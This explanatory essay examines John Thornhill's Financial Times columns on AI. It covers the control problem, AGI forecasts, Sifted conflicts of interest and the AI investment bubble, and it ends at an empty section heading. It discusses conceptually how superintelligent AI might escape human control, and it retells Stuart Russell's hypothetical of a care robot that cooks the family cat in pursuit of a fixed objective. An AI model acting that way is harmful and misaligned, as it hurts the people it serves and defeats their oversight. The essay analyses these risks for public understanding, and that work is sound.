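# John Thornhill's Financial Times column on AI risk and governance

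## Who John Thornhill is and what the column covers

John Thornhill is a journalist at the Financial Times (FT), where he writes a weekly column on how technology affects economies, politics and private life. He has written about artificial intelligence for about a decade, including how dangerous it might become, who should oversee the companies building it, and whether investors are too enthusiastic about it. He started covering technology late in his career, after working largely in foreign news. He also has a business interest in the technology world, as a co-founder of Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. The FT owns part of the site.

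Thornhill joined the FT as a graduate trainee in 1989, according to the podcast Media Focus, or in 1988, according to an older biography, NGMF's *John Thornhill*. The 1989 date roughly fits the "27 years ago" in the FT's January 2016 announcement, carried in InPublishing's *FT appoints deputy editor and innovation editor*. He had studied history at Oxford and Soviet politics at the London School of Economics, and in 1994 he was the paper's Moscow correspondent. He was later Asia editor, Paris bureau chief and editor of the European edition, then news editor from January 2009 and deputy editor from September 2012. NGMF credits him with reports from 36 countries and interviews with 13 heads of state or government, including Vladimir Putin. His background is in reporting and newsroom management, and he tends to approach a technical dispute by asking people about it.

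Thornhill turned to technology on 1 February 2016, when he handed the deputy editorship to Roula Khalaf and became the FT's first "innovation editor". The title is a little misleading at first, because much of the innovation was to happen inside the FT. According to The Drum's *Financial Times appoints first ever innovation editor to maximise digital presence* (2016), he was to run the paper's global comment team and find new digital forms for opinion writing. He also expected to write differently about technology. The paper had always covered it "as a vertical", he said in *The Financial Times aims to transform its comment section* on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, and he could now look at issues "on a more horizontal basis". Four years later, the communications agency Cognito's *Sifted* (2020) described the job as strengthening technology coverage, writing a regular column and looking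 for new ventures.

Thornhill appears to have been innovation editor since February 2016, though one credit line leaves out the title. In the credit line of his *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* (2023), as reposted by Today in the Markets, he is only the "founder of Sifted". In that of *AI's double bubble trouble* (2025), he is innovation editor. The trade paper Press Gazette gave him that title in 2019 and November 2021, the FT's own podcast did so in September 2024 and in 2026, and Media Focus lists him in the job "since 2016" with no break. These records make it unlikely that he left the post and came back, but they don't rule it out, because none of them dates from the spring of 2023.

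Thornhill presented the podcast Tech Tonic from its start on 2 November 2016 (the Financial Times' *Introducing FT Tech Tonic* gives only the day and month, but the weekday fits that year). My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast FT Tech Tonic* lists his interviews with the heads of the chip designer Graphcore and the cyber security firm Darktrace, and with critics such as Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In late 2023 he and his colleague Madhumita Murgia made a five-part series on human-level AI, the Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI*. He is no longer the only host. Murad Ahmed hosts the 2026 season on the AI laboratories, and Thornhill is a guest in the episode about Anthropic.

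The column also covers many subjects besides AI. Excerpts from 2016 and 2017 in *John Thornhill*, on the blog Afflictor, cover driverless cars, online education, the economics of low earth orbit and the ownership of personal data, as well as autonomous weapons and an interview with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. *John Thornhill*, an author page kept by the Benton Institute, a communications policy organisation, also includes pieces on internet access during the pandemic and on a New York venue owner that used facial recognition to turn away lawyers from firms suing it.

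### How he builds a column

In *John Thornhill*, the organisers of the Helsinki start-up conference Slush describe the column as weekly and award-winning. It usually appears on a Thursday, as it did on 20 April 2023 and 16 October 2025. The column is short, at about 700 words on the first of those dates and a little under 900 on the second, which leaves room for one dispute and a few people's views.

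*AI's double bubble trouble* shows the method. Thornhill opens with warnings from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several investment banks that technology shares looked as expensive as before the dotcom crash. The second paragraph gives the reply of Silicon Valley investors, who distinguish an industrial bubble (overinvestment that leaves useful infrastructure behind) from a financial one (share prices that outrun any likely earnings). Thornhill gives his own verdict in the same paragraph, writing that "the strong likelihood is that we are experiencing both." He devotes paragraphs three to five to the best advocate of the opposing view he could find, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In the sixth he answers with two pointed questions about company valuations, and in the seventh he reports what unnamed fund managers are watching. Paragraph eight cites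 the chair of OpenAI, Bret Taylor, who had conceded to another publication that there was a bubble, and paragraph nine cites the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who said the same on a London stage that week. In the tenth and eleventh, Thornhill draws on an essay by two technology analysts to question whether AI spending will leave lasting infrastructure at all. The last paragraph describes Wolfram's hopes for scientific discovery and ends with a question about the price.

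Thornhill argues very little of this in his own voice. His opinion appears only in a few sentences and in the order in which he presents his sources, so a reader looking for his view can easily quote Schmidt's by mistake. Schmidt spoke to him directly, but Wolfram spoke at a public event, and the words of Taylor and the analysts had already appeared elsewhere. A column like this is good evidence of what prominent people were saying in a given week, but much weaker evidence that any of them was right, because 900 words leave no space to test a claim.

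### Sifted and the conference stage

Schmidt made his remarks at the Sifted Summit, an event run by the company that Thornhill co-founded. Lewin (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, introduced the podcast version of the conversation on 14 October, two days before the column, which has Schmidt speaking "at the Sifted summit last week". Neither the reprinted text nor its credit line identifies Thornhill as Sifted's founder and editorial director, though the April 2023 credit line did disclose that he founded it.

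Thornhill and Caspar Woolley, a founder of the taxi app Hailo, launched Sifted in January 2019. The FT took a 25% stake and licensed its brand to the site, and sponsors supplied part of the income, as Tobitt (2019) reported in *FT backs new website aimed at capturing younger generation of European entrepreneurs*. In 2021 the private equity firm ScaleUp Capital paid £4mn for a quarter of the company and became its largest shareholder. That cut the FT's stake to 14%, though the paper kept a board seat, according to Kersley (2021) in *FT-backed site for start-ups Sifted takes £4m for 25% stake*. "Although we are backed by the FT, we're not backstopped by the FT," Thornhill told Kersley. In June 2024 the FT spent £614,000 to raise its stake from 14.4% to 17.5%, and within months it wrote £550,000 off the value of the investment. Yahoo Finance's *Financial Times writes off 90pc of investment in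 European tech coverage* (2025) put the write-off in the context of a downturn in European technology funding. Neither Tobitt nor Kersley gives the size of any stake Thornhill himself may hold.

Sifted does better when money flows into start-ups, and Thornhill, its editorial director, writes columns on whether too much money is flowing into technology. Readers should know about that interest, but the October 2025 column gives little sign that it biases his judgment. He let Schmidt make the case for bubbles, then concluded that a financial bubble was probably under way, a view unlikely to please a company that sells tickets to investors. Sifted's own journalism is also mixed. Cognito found some soft profiles in which executives answered written questions with little challenge, but also tough reporting on the failures of digital banks.

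The subtler worry is that Thornhill will find executives easy to quote because he spends so much time at events with them. Press Gazette gave the expected attendance at one Sifted Summit as 3,000 founders, operators and investors. Thornhill also started the FT125 forum, which holds monthly events for senior business executives, according to KPMG's *John Thornhill*, and he runs the FT's Future Forum, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. At the DLD conference in Munich, he has shared or chaired panels with managers from Google, SAP and Infineon. In January 2026 he was on stage there with Thomas Preuss of the investment firm DTCP when the firm announced a new fund, according to DLD's *John Thornhill*. In a small example from the April 2023 column, Thornhill writes that the unnamed founder of a leading AI company "tells me" something, while critics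 of such companies appear at some length, but through a statement they had already published.

### Tracing and dating an article

Most FT originals are behind a paywall, so anyone studying the column depends partly on copies. An FT page with a visible byline and date establishes who wrote a column and when. A full reprint with both is nearly as reliable, and the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, which hosted the Wolfram interview, has one of the October 2025 column on its website. The text also helps confirm that column's date, because Thornhill writes that the Sifted Summit took place the previous week, as does Sifted (2025) in a post of 13 October.

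Syndicated copies, which other newspapers publish under licence, are harder to use because they often carry a new headline and a later date. Without a byline, subject matter is not enough to attribute an article to Thornhill, even when it fits his column as closely as the Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), a plea to slow AI innovation.

Today in the Markets reposts the whole April 2023 column without an author's name, so the attribution needs outside support. The phrase "founder of Sifted" could in principle mean Woolley. The link-sharing site Upcarta lists the same headline under Thornhill's name with the date 20 April 2023. It also shows a post from the next day in which the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas praises Thornhill for the piece and quotes a sentence that matches the repost word for word. Together, the listing and the post make the attribution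 secure. Partial reposts such as Afflictor's name the author but include only the passages the blogger liked, so they can't be used to check the rest of a column.

A weekly column written for ten years comes to roughly 500 pieces, and the ones that circulate freely are not a random sample. The London institute reprinted a column that quotes from its own event, and Tasioulas recommended one that quotes him. Columns about AI that mention famous people probably also spread further than columns on subjects such as broadband policy. A reader can therefore make firm statements about a single article, but would need the full paywalled archive to claim that Thornhill has grown more worried over the years or that he seldom mentions some subject.

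### The terms he uses

Thornhill writes for general readers but tends to use the vocabulary of the AI debate without explaining it. A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which prompted much of the argument in 2023. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a hypothetical or emerging system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive sometimes mean different things by it, and Wolfram dismissed the term as "meaningless" in the October 2025 column. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

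The *control problem* is the question of how to ensure that an AI more capable than its makers still does what they want. The maker of an ordinary machine can spot a fault and correct it, but that becomes doubtful once the machine understands its own workings, and its makers' plans, better than they do. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. A stock market crash doesn't qualify, and neither does mass unemployment, however bad, if people can recover. Someone can also believe in powerful AI without believing that it poses an existential risk. For the first episode of *Superintelligent AI*, Thornhill and Murgia interviewed two pioneers of the field, Yoshua Bengio, who was worried about existential risk, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who wasn't.

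People who worry about AI have tended to fall into two camps. The *AI safety* camp stresses loss of control and catastrophe, while the *AI ethics* camp stresses harms already present, such as biased decisions and the concentration of corporate power. Thornhill takes the labels from Tasioulas, who suggests that the two camps are mostly arguing about different things, since safety people trace the problem to the technology and want a technical solution, whereas ethics people look to the society and economy around it. Other writers draw the same distinction with less neutral names. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) calls the camps "doomsayers" and "reformers", sides with the reformers, and cites a system that marks down résumés because they look like a woman's as a typical present harm.

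The safety and ethics camps overlap more than you might expect from their labels. In a December 2023 episode of Tech Tonic, Thornhill and Murgia spoke to Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture who is in the safety camp, and to Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known ethics researchers. Both were uneasy about the lasting influence that the Extropians, a group of futurists from the early 1990s, have had on the AI industry.

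## Columns built on interviews: could people lose control of AI?

Thornhill's writing on the control problem draws mostly on what a few experts told him or had said elsewhere. The main pieces are a long profile of Nick Bostrom in 2016, a column on the computer scientist Stuart Russell from about 2019, and two columns from the spring of 2023. The first two each mainly report one thinker's argument, while in the 2023 columns Thornhill makes recommendations of his own.

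### Nick Bostrom and the case for an early start

Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, profiled Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where about a dozen researchers studied threats to human survival. Bostrom ranked runaway AI first among them, partly because extinction would kill everyone alive and rule out everyone who might have lived later, possibly around other stars. He therefore argued that preventing it would do far more good than curing cancer or ending extreme poverty, even if the threat were remote.

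Bostrom also argued that work on the control problem should start early, because he thought it might be hard but solvable if enough mathematical talent went into it in time. Some critics had told him that the problem would be easy or might never arise, and others that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. He noticed that both groups concluded that people should do nothing today. Starting early would waste a little effort if the problem turned out to be easy, but if it turned out to be hard and nobody had started, people would find out too late. He told Thornhill that some of this work made sense whether the risk was 1% or 80%, because his position was "not sensitive to one's level of optimism".

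That argument is strong for cheap measures but much weaker for expensive ones. An 80% risk carries 80 times the expected loss of a 1% risk. Paying a few dozen researchers may be worthwhile at either figure, but stopping an industry could be worth it at 80% and not at 1%. So the odds do matter when someone proposes an expensive measure, as campaigners did in 2023.

Thornhill did look for an opposing view. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom, and didn't want to criticise him in public, said that superintelligence would not make a list of the top ten existential threats. "It is a second half of the 21st century problem," the academic added. This judgement is hard to assess without knowing the academic's name or field, or which ten threats rank higher.

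The remark also conflicts less with the profile's main forecast than it first seems to. Thornhill writes that the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson used a survey of AI researchers, cited in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to estimate a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. These figures leave a 50% chance that it arrives after 2050 or never. The sceptic could accept all of them and still disagree with Bostrom about whether to start work decades ahead.

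Thornhill then gives a reason to distrust such numbers. Russell had pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, one day before Leo Szilard worked out conceptually how to release it. More recently, the prediction in 2014 was that a machine would need a decade to beat the best human Go player, but AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, did it in two years. Experts expected too little in both cases, but Bostrom also mentioned the AI "winters", when startling advances gave way to slow progress, and he declined to predict the near future.

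Bostrom thought general regulation of AI would be "premature", though he saw a use for rules on self-driving cars, data privacy and surveillance. He worried more about openness. OpenAI, founded the year before as a non-profit, was promising to publish its work and share its patents, and Bostrom feared that less scrupulous researchers would rush ahead and skip the safety measures. Thornhill gives no verdict and lets Bostrom have the last word.

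### Stuart Russell and the machine that asks first

The NZ Herald reprinted the next piece under Thornhill's byline without a date, but it must come from around October 2019. Thornhill calls *Human Compatible* Russell's latest book, and CHAI, Russell's own research centre at Berkeley, announced in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019) that it came out on 8 October that year. The Financial Times published Thornhill's podcast interview with Russell, *Stuart Russell on losing control of AI* (2019), on 21 October.

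Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which the designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it, ignoring anything the designer forgot to include. In his example, a parent who is running late asks a care robot to make the children's dinner. The fridge is empty, so the robot works out the nutritional value of the cat and cooks it.

Russell wants machines that are unsure what people want and therefore check with them. An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty would lead a machine to ask. Suppose the robot assigns a 95% chance that the family won't mind losing the cat, making dinner worth 1, and a 5% chance that they will be horrified, making it worth −100. Cooking without asking is worth 0.95 − 5, or about −4. If asking lowers the value by 0.1 and the robot cooks only with permission, the plan is worth 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85, so it should ask.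 A robot that is certain of its objective gives no weight to the chance that the family will be horrified, so it has no reason to ask.

A robot intelligent enough to predict that people will be upset if it cooks the cat could still cook it, if nothing in its objective makes their being upset matter. Thornhill spends most of the column on a harder problem. Asking people what they want works if there is one person to ask and that person knows the answer. Thornhill wonders who decides when people disagree, how to weigh the old against the young and the unborn, and what happens when someone, like King Midas, makes a foolish choice and regrets it. He also cites "wireheading", the artificial stimulation of the brain, as a sign that a machine might satisfy our preferences by changing them. Russell's method could help a machine learn what one person wants, but it can't by itself determine whose wishes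 should win. That is a political question, which Thornhill notes democracies and markets are already supposed to be answering.

Russell also compared the fossil-fuel industry to an AI system. Society gave it the fixed objective of maximising profit, he told Thornhill, "and it has won". The comparison usefully shows that a badly chosen objective can do great harm without a superhuman machine. But it somewhat understates the role of the public, who wanted cheap energy and bought it. Governments can also tax an oil company or break it up, and they may not have such power over a machine that is cleverer than they are. Thornhill uses the comparison to introduce carbon taxes, which make companies pay for damage they would otherwise ignore, and suggests that programmers need to build in social preferences in a similar way.

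Nobody in the column argues with Russell. Thornhill calls him "something of an outlier" among AI researchers, but mentions the majority only as people whom Russell accuses of "denialism". Poole (2019), reviewing the book in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, reports that Russell guessed superhuman AI was about 80 years away, though readers of the column may have thought he expected it soon. Russell has since become more urgent. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that disaster was inevitable without regulation, and that the head of one of the biggest AI companies was frightened too but couldn't slow down because rivals would overtake him.

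### The pause letter and the columns of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, called in an open letter for a six-month halt to developing the most advanced AI models, to give better governance time to catch up. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes one of the letter's questions: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Over 1,100 people had signed the letter when Thornhill first wrote about it, and over 27,000 had signed three weeks later.

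His first response was a column of 30 March, available in The Irish Times as *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train*. Upcarta lists the column (Thornhill 2023) under his name, alongside a post in which the journalist Stephen Bush praises him for it, so the byline is secure. Thornhill separates three strands in the alarm about AI. He finds moral panic the easiest to dismiss, and recalls the churchmen who objected that Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod interfered with the "artillery of heaven". The second strand is commercial interest. OpenAI had taken on a capped-profit form in 2019 to raise money, and some of its critics were rivals who would gain if it slowed down. The third, which he thinks most important, is the genuine concern of "many serious AI experts" about the speed and direction of the technology.

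This sorts the critics by motive, which doesn't show whether they are right. Even a jealous rival can be right about a dangerous product. Thornhill also doesn't say how many serious experts disagreed. But his conclusion, that independent institutions should have the power to audit AI companies' algorithms and restrict their use, doesn't depend much on which experts are right. Audits would be useful even if the experts he cites were too gloomy, because an audit is one way to check whether they were.

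The column of 20 April, *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, starts from an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. (Thornhill dates it to 1964, Prospect to 1965.) Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine can design a better machine than people can. The new machine can then design an even better one, and people quickly fall behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". They would never need to invent anything again, provided the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's line in the 2016 profile about "the last invention humans will ever need to make" echoes this.

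The argument is weakest on speed. A better design may need more chips, more electricity and slower experiments, and each round of improvement may bring less than the one before. Machines would still overtake people, but people might have time to notice and correct mistakes. Thornhill doesn't discuss this possibility, which was still rather abstract in 2023 but is less so now. In 2023 campaigners had asked the laboratories to stop. In a 2026 statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in his newsletter, chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warned that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that work.

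Thornhill next discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing safety group. That spring, Yudkowsky had written that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, and that governments should consider air strikes on data centres that defied a ban. Thornhill calls this sort of talk "hyperventilating". He also cites the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and Emily Bender, who objected that dreams of utopia or apocalypse distract from the harm AI companies are already doing, such as widening inequality and polluting public information.

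John Tasioulas is only partly right that the two camps are mostly arguing about different things. Some critics of the safety camp disagree with it about the facts, because they think AGI may never exist. Even if the camps agreed on the facts, they would still be competing for the same regulators' attention, which is what the ethics researchers were complaining about. Thornhill says he pities the policymaker. He proposes that regulators enforce existing law on human rights, privacy, data and competition now, updating it where necessary, while a debate about "more radical approaches" deals with the longer term.

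His radical approach comes from Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who had just written an FT essay on slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI". Longreads summarises the essay as a plea for more safety research, more collaboration between companies and some government oversight. Hogarth wanted legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath, and an international agency to research AGI on the model of Cern, the European particle physics laboratory. Thornhill calls the agency "a smart idea" but can't see how anyone would create it quickly. He also writes that it would nullify the dangers of a private race, but it would do so only if the companies joined it or governments stopped them from carrying on alone. Cern didn't face this problem because companies weren't racing to discover particles for profit.

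In the Today in the Markets text, Thornhill himself calls it "madness" to rely on companies out for profit to protect everyone else while they pursue AGI, "however remote" the possibility. With that qualification, his position, like Bostrom's, doesn't depend on the odds. His claim is about incentives, and it would be reasonable even if every expert he quotes had the dates wrong. He doesn't say that AGI is near or that it will escape control.

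### How much the experts' word is worth

Thornhill uses some experts for their arguments and others for their judgment, and the two deserve different amounts of trust. Readers can check the arguments he takes from Russell and Good. In the April column, though, the unnamed founder of an AI company offers a judgment about how close AGI is, which readers can't check, and the founder has an obvious interest in AGI seeming close.

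Experts' forecasts of AI have a mixed record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record in geopolitics, expected much slower progress than occurred. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher picture, with only one hit among five settled forecasts. But the Ledger picks the loudest public claims, and it has settled too few for the percentage to mean much. Its misses include predictions that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Together, the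 two records suggest that experts are more reliable on the general direction of AI than on particular dates.

The more serious gap in these pieces is that nobody who builds AI systems explains under their own name why the worry about losing control might be misplaced. Among those who comment on the danger, Bostrom, his anonymous colleague and Tasioulas were all at Oxford. Thornhill knew the sceptical case, because he and Madhumita Murgia put the question to Yann LeCun on their podcast that November, but the columns don't include it.

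### Forecasts then and now

The founder told Thornhill in April 2023 that it was no longer "absolutely crazy" to expect AGI by 2030. Some prominent forecasters now expect it sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that it was two to three years away, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier that year he had said three to five, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In November, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates earlier the same month in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

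Others expect a much longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, includes LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters. LEAP sets a high bar for AGI, which must beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, in Thornhill | cited July 2016 | human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 |
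| Unnamed founder, in Today in the Markets | April 2023 | AGI | 2030 no longer "absolutely crazy" |
| LEAP panel, in Lee | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the strict definition above | median 2050 |
| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | October 2026 | a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
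| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | over 50% before 2028 |

LEAP's median is the same year as Nilsson's, although LEAP's forecast was made a decade later. The strict definition explains some of that, and the panel answered in the spring, before the latest forecasts moved. Todd's results also give reason to suspect that panels like this one forecast too late. Even so, the six answers in the table aren't all to the same question. Lee similarly complains that the 2026 *State of AI Report*, an annual review that Hogarth has co-written in the past, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can judge whether the prediction is right. The founder's remark to Thornhill has the same fault.

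Nilsson's 10% by 2030 now looks too low and the Oxford sceptic's "second half of the 21st century" much too late, though neither is settled yet. Short timelines don't show that people will lose control, but they take away the head start Bostrom was counting on. In 2016 he thought regulation was premature, with the machine perhaps decades away. Hassabis, who thinks it is two or three years away, told the Wall Street Journal that hasty laws would almost certainly be the wrong ones, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. If both are right, regulation went from premature to rushed with little time in between for the auditors Thornhill asked for in March 2023.

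## Columns built on history, market figures and studies: is AI overhyped?

### Old scares and counterfeit people

New technologies have often provoked fears that looked silly a few decades later. A 2023 column attributed to Thornhill uses press cuttings of such fears, collected by the online Pessimists Archive, to put the alarm about AI in proportion. It also warns that a long record of false alarms doesn't prove today's pessimists wrong. The column's FT headline and exact date are unconfirmed, but it can't be much older than May 2023, because it discusses an essay that the philosopher Daniel Dennett published that spring.

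The warning is sound, partly because an archive of mistaken fears leaves out the fears that came true. An archive of early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol would make pessimists look wise.

Even a fair count of past predictions would leave some reason to worry. Suppose, as an illustration, that 50 earlier technologies had each provoked predictions of catastrophe and that all 50 predictions were wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives (0 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 2%, for the next one. That would be reassuring for most inventions, but it is a high chance for one that might cause human extinction, and Bostrom thought early work worthwhile at 1%. The historical record also couldn't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

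People can also draw opposite lessons from the same episode. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* cites the Luddites, who attacked English textile factories in the 1810s to destroy machines that could each match the output of many workers, but didn't stop the machines. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem*, a syndicated FT article with no named author, calls the Luddites "rational economic actors" because ordinary workers waited decades for a share of the gains. These accounts are compatible, since the Luddites' defeat is relevant to whether protest will stop AI, while a 50-year-old who fears for her job has more reason to care about how long workers waited.

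Historical comparisons are most useful when the same factors still apply. Companies still need years to reorganise around a new machine, which fits the view, published in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2025), that AI may rival steam and electricity but will take time to have its full economic effect. History is a poor guide to dangers that depend on something new. The history of looms, for example, has little bearing on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, because looms could not design better looms.

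Dennett's fear also depends on something new, though not on superintelligence. He argued in The Atlantic that AI lets anybody make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real ones online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and urging governments to outlaw making them. In a passage reproduced in *The problem with counterfeit people* (2023), he reasons that democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls people's attention can control what they consent to. Counterfeit people are good at capturing attention because they can exploit our fears, so citizens might accept their own subjugation without being forced.

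Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay "alarmist". One reply to Dennett is that people adapt to forgery, as they learned to distrust emails from foreign princes. But if citizens adapt by doubting everyone they meet online, counterfeit people will fool fewer of them, and real people will find it harder to persuade anyone.

The column's remedies are watermarks and verified accounts. Dennett based the watermark idea on banknotes, many of which carry the EURion Constellation, a pattern of small rings that photocopiers detect so they can block copying. He thought such measures had reduced counterfeit money to a nuisance for most people. The comparison with money is limited because few institutions print banknotes and few companies make copiers, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can run an openly available AI model and leave the watermark out. A watermark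 can show that a text came from a machine, but its absence doesn't show that a person wrote it. Verified accounts avoid this problem by identifying people instead, which doesn't require the forger's cooperation. But they make anonymity harder, and a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's words.

### The double bubble, one year on

In "AI's double bubble trouble" (16 October 2025), Thornhill turns from exaggerated fears about AI to the exaggerated hopes for it. His evidence for a financial bubble is mainly two valuations. OpenAI, then privately owned, was valued at $500bn while on course to burn $8.5bn of cash that year. Palantir, a data and AI company, traded at 225 times its expected earnings, the highest multiple in the S&P 500 index. If that multiple eventually fell to, say, 25, Palantir's earnings would have to grow ninefold just to keep its share price level. Over ten years,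 that means growth of about 25% a year.

Eric Schmidt replied that "bubbles are great", because they push capital into frontier technology and infrastructure. He thought AI "underhyped, not overhyped", and said a company that reached AGI and then superintelligence would probably be worth more than any other in history. Some companies go bust in a boom, and Thornhill mentions Global Crossing, which laid telecoms networks in the 1990s, and the Channel Tunnel, which needed new capital twice. Schmidt didn't expect the same of financially robust AI companies, whose investors "are not stupid".

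An example with invented numbers shows the merit in his thought experiment. If OpenAI had a 5% chance of becoming worth $10tn and would otherwise be worth nothing, its fair price would be 0.05 × $10tn, or $500bn, the figure Thornhill doubts. Investors would still lose everything 19 times out of 20. Thornhill says that such valuations resemble "expensive lottery tickets" at worst, but a lottery ticket can be fairly priced. Schmidt could therefore be right that the investors aren't stupid even if OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, is right that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money".

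Nobody knows how to measure the 5%, yet halving it would halve the company's value. Schmidt also assumes that one company would keep the profits, but rivals might catch up or a government might refuse to leave superintelligence in private hands. His point about robust companies applies better to Google, which can pay for data centres out of its profits, than to the weaker firms in the column. Some fund managers were watching bitcoin miners such as Cipher Mining and Terawulf, which were moving into AI computing largely with borrowed money and could be in trouble if demand fell.

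Thornhill's most interesting evidence is about industrial bubbles, which are supposedly good because they leave something useful behind. Railway booms, for example, ruined investors but left railways. But the technology analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren estimated that about a third of AI investment goes into short-lived assets such as Nvidia's graphics chips, which are useful for frontier work for about three years.

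Suppose a company spends $30bn on chips that last three years and $60bn on buildings and power supply that last 20. Spreading each cost evenly over the asset's life gives $10bn a year for the chips and $3bn for everything else. The chips are a third of the spending but more than three-quarters of the annual cost. If everything lasted 20 years, the annual cost would be $4.5bn instead of $13bn. Replacing the chips every three years at the same price would cost about $200bn over the 20 years.

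The example somewhat understates the value of old chips, which can still do less demanding work. But it shows why the comparison with railways is shaky. If the IMF is right that the full economic effect will take time, much of the return could arrive after today's chips are obsolete. A bankrupt railway company could leave its track to a patient new owner, but the new owner of a bankrupt AI company may soon need to buy new chips. Azhar and Warren also thought the chips' short lives might make investors more disciplined. Azhar doesn't seem to have turned pessimistic since then. In *Model Behavior*, Azhar and Swedback (2026) hyperlink the question of whether a bubble is about to burst to a piece by Azhar with "still no bubble" in its web address.

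Stephen Wolfram also saw a bubble but was hopeful about the technology. Humans each have about 100bn neurons to understand the universe, and he wondered what would become possible if AI in effect gave us 100tn. He and Schmidt disagree less than the column's layout suggests, since both expect AI to do extraordinary things and neither denies there is a bubble.

The past year's developments have supported both men's views on AI capabilities. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. That is roughly what Wolfram was hoping for, though mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug still needs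 trials.

The finances are harder to interpret. OpenAI took in $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn, according to "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (The Next Web, November 2026). It spent about $2 for every dollar of revenue. The loss for that quarter alone was larger than the $8.5bn that worried Thornhill for the whole of 2025, although his figure measured cash burned rather than operating loss. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat in October and November, at about $50bn, according to "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (Fortune, December 2026).

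Investors have nonetheless come to value AI companies more highly. Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 was the largest on record, and investors valued the company at roughly $1.75tn on its first day of trading, the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". That is three and a half times the OpenAI valuation that Thornhill questioned. The shares dropped below their offer price within a week and then recovered to about 45% above it. This does not refute him, because a rising price is not evidence against a claim that prices are too high. The Bank of England is also still worried. In late November it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and some share prices "stretched", according to Reuters (November 2026), in "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges".

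Higher earnings would be better evidence against a financial bubble, and in the long run they depend on AI making its customers more productive. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey told Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, that new technology doesn't necessarily raise productivity. Schmidt gave himself five or ten years to be proved right, a period that ends in 2030 at the earliest.

### Why good chatbots gave poor results

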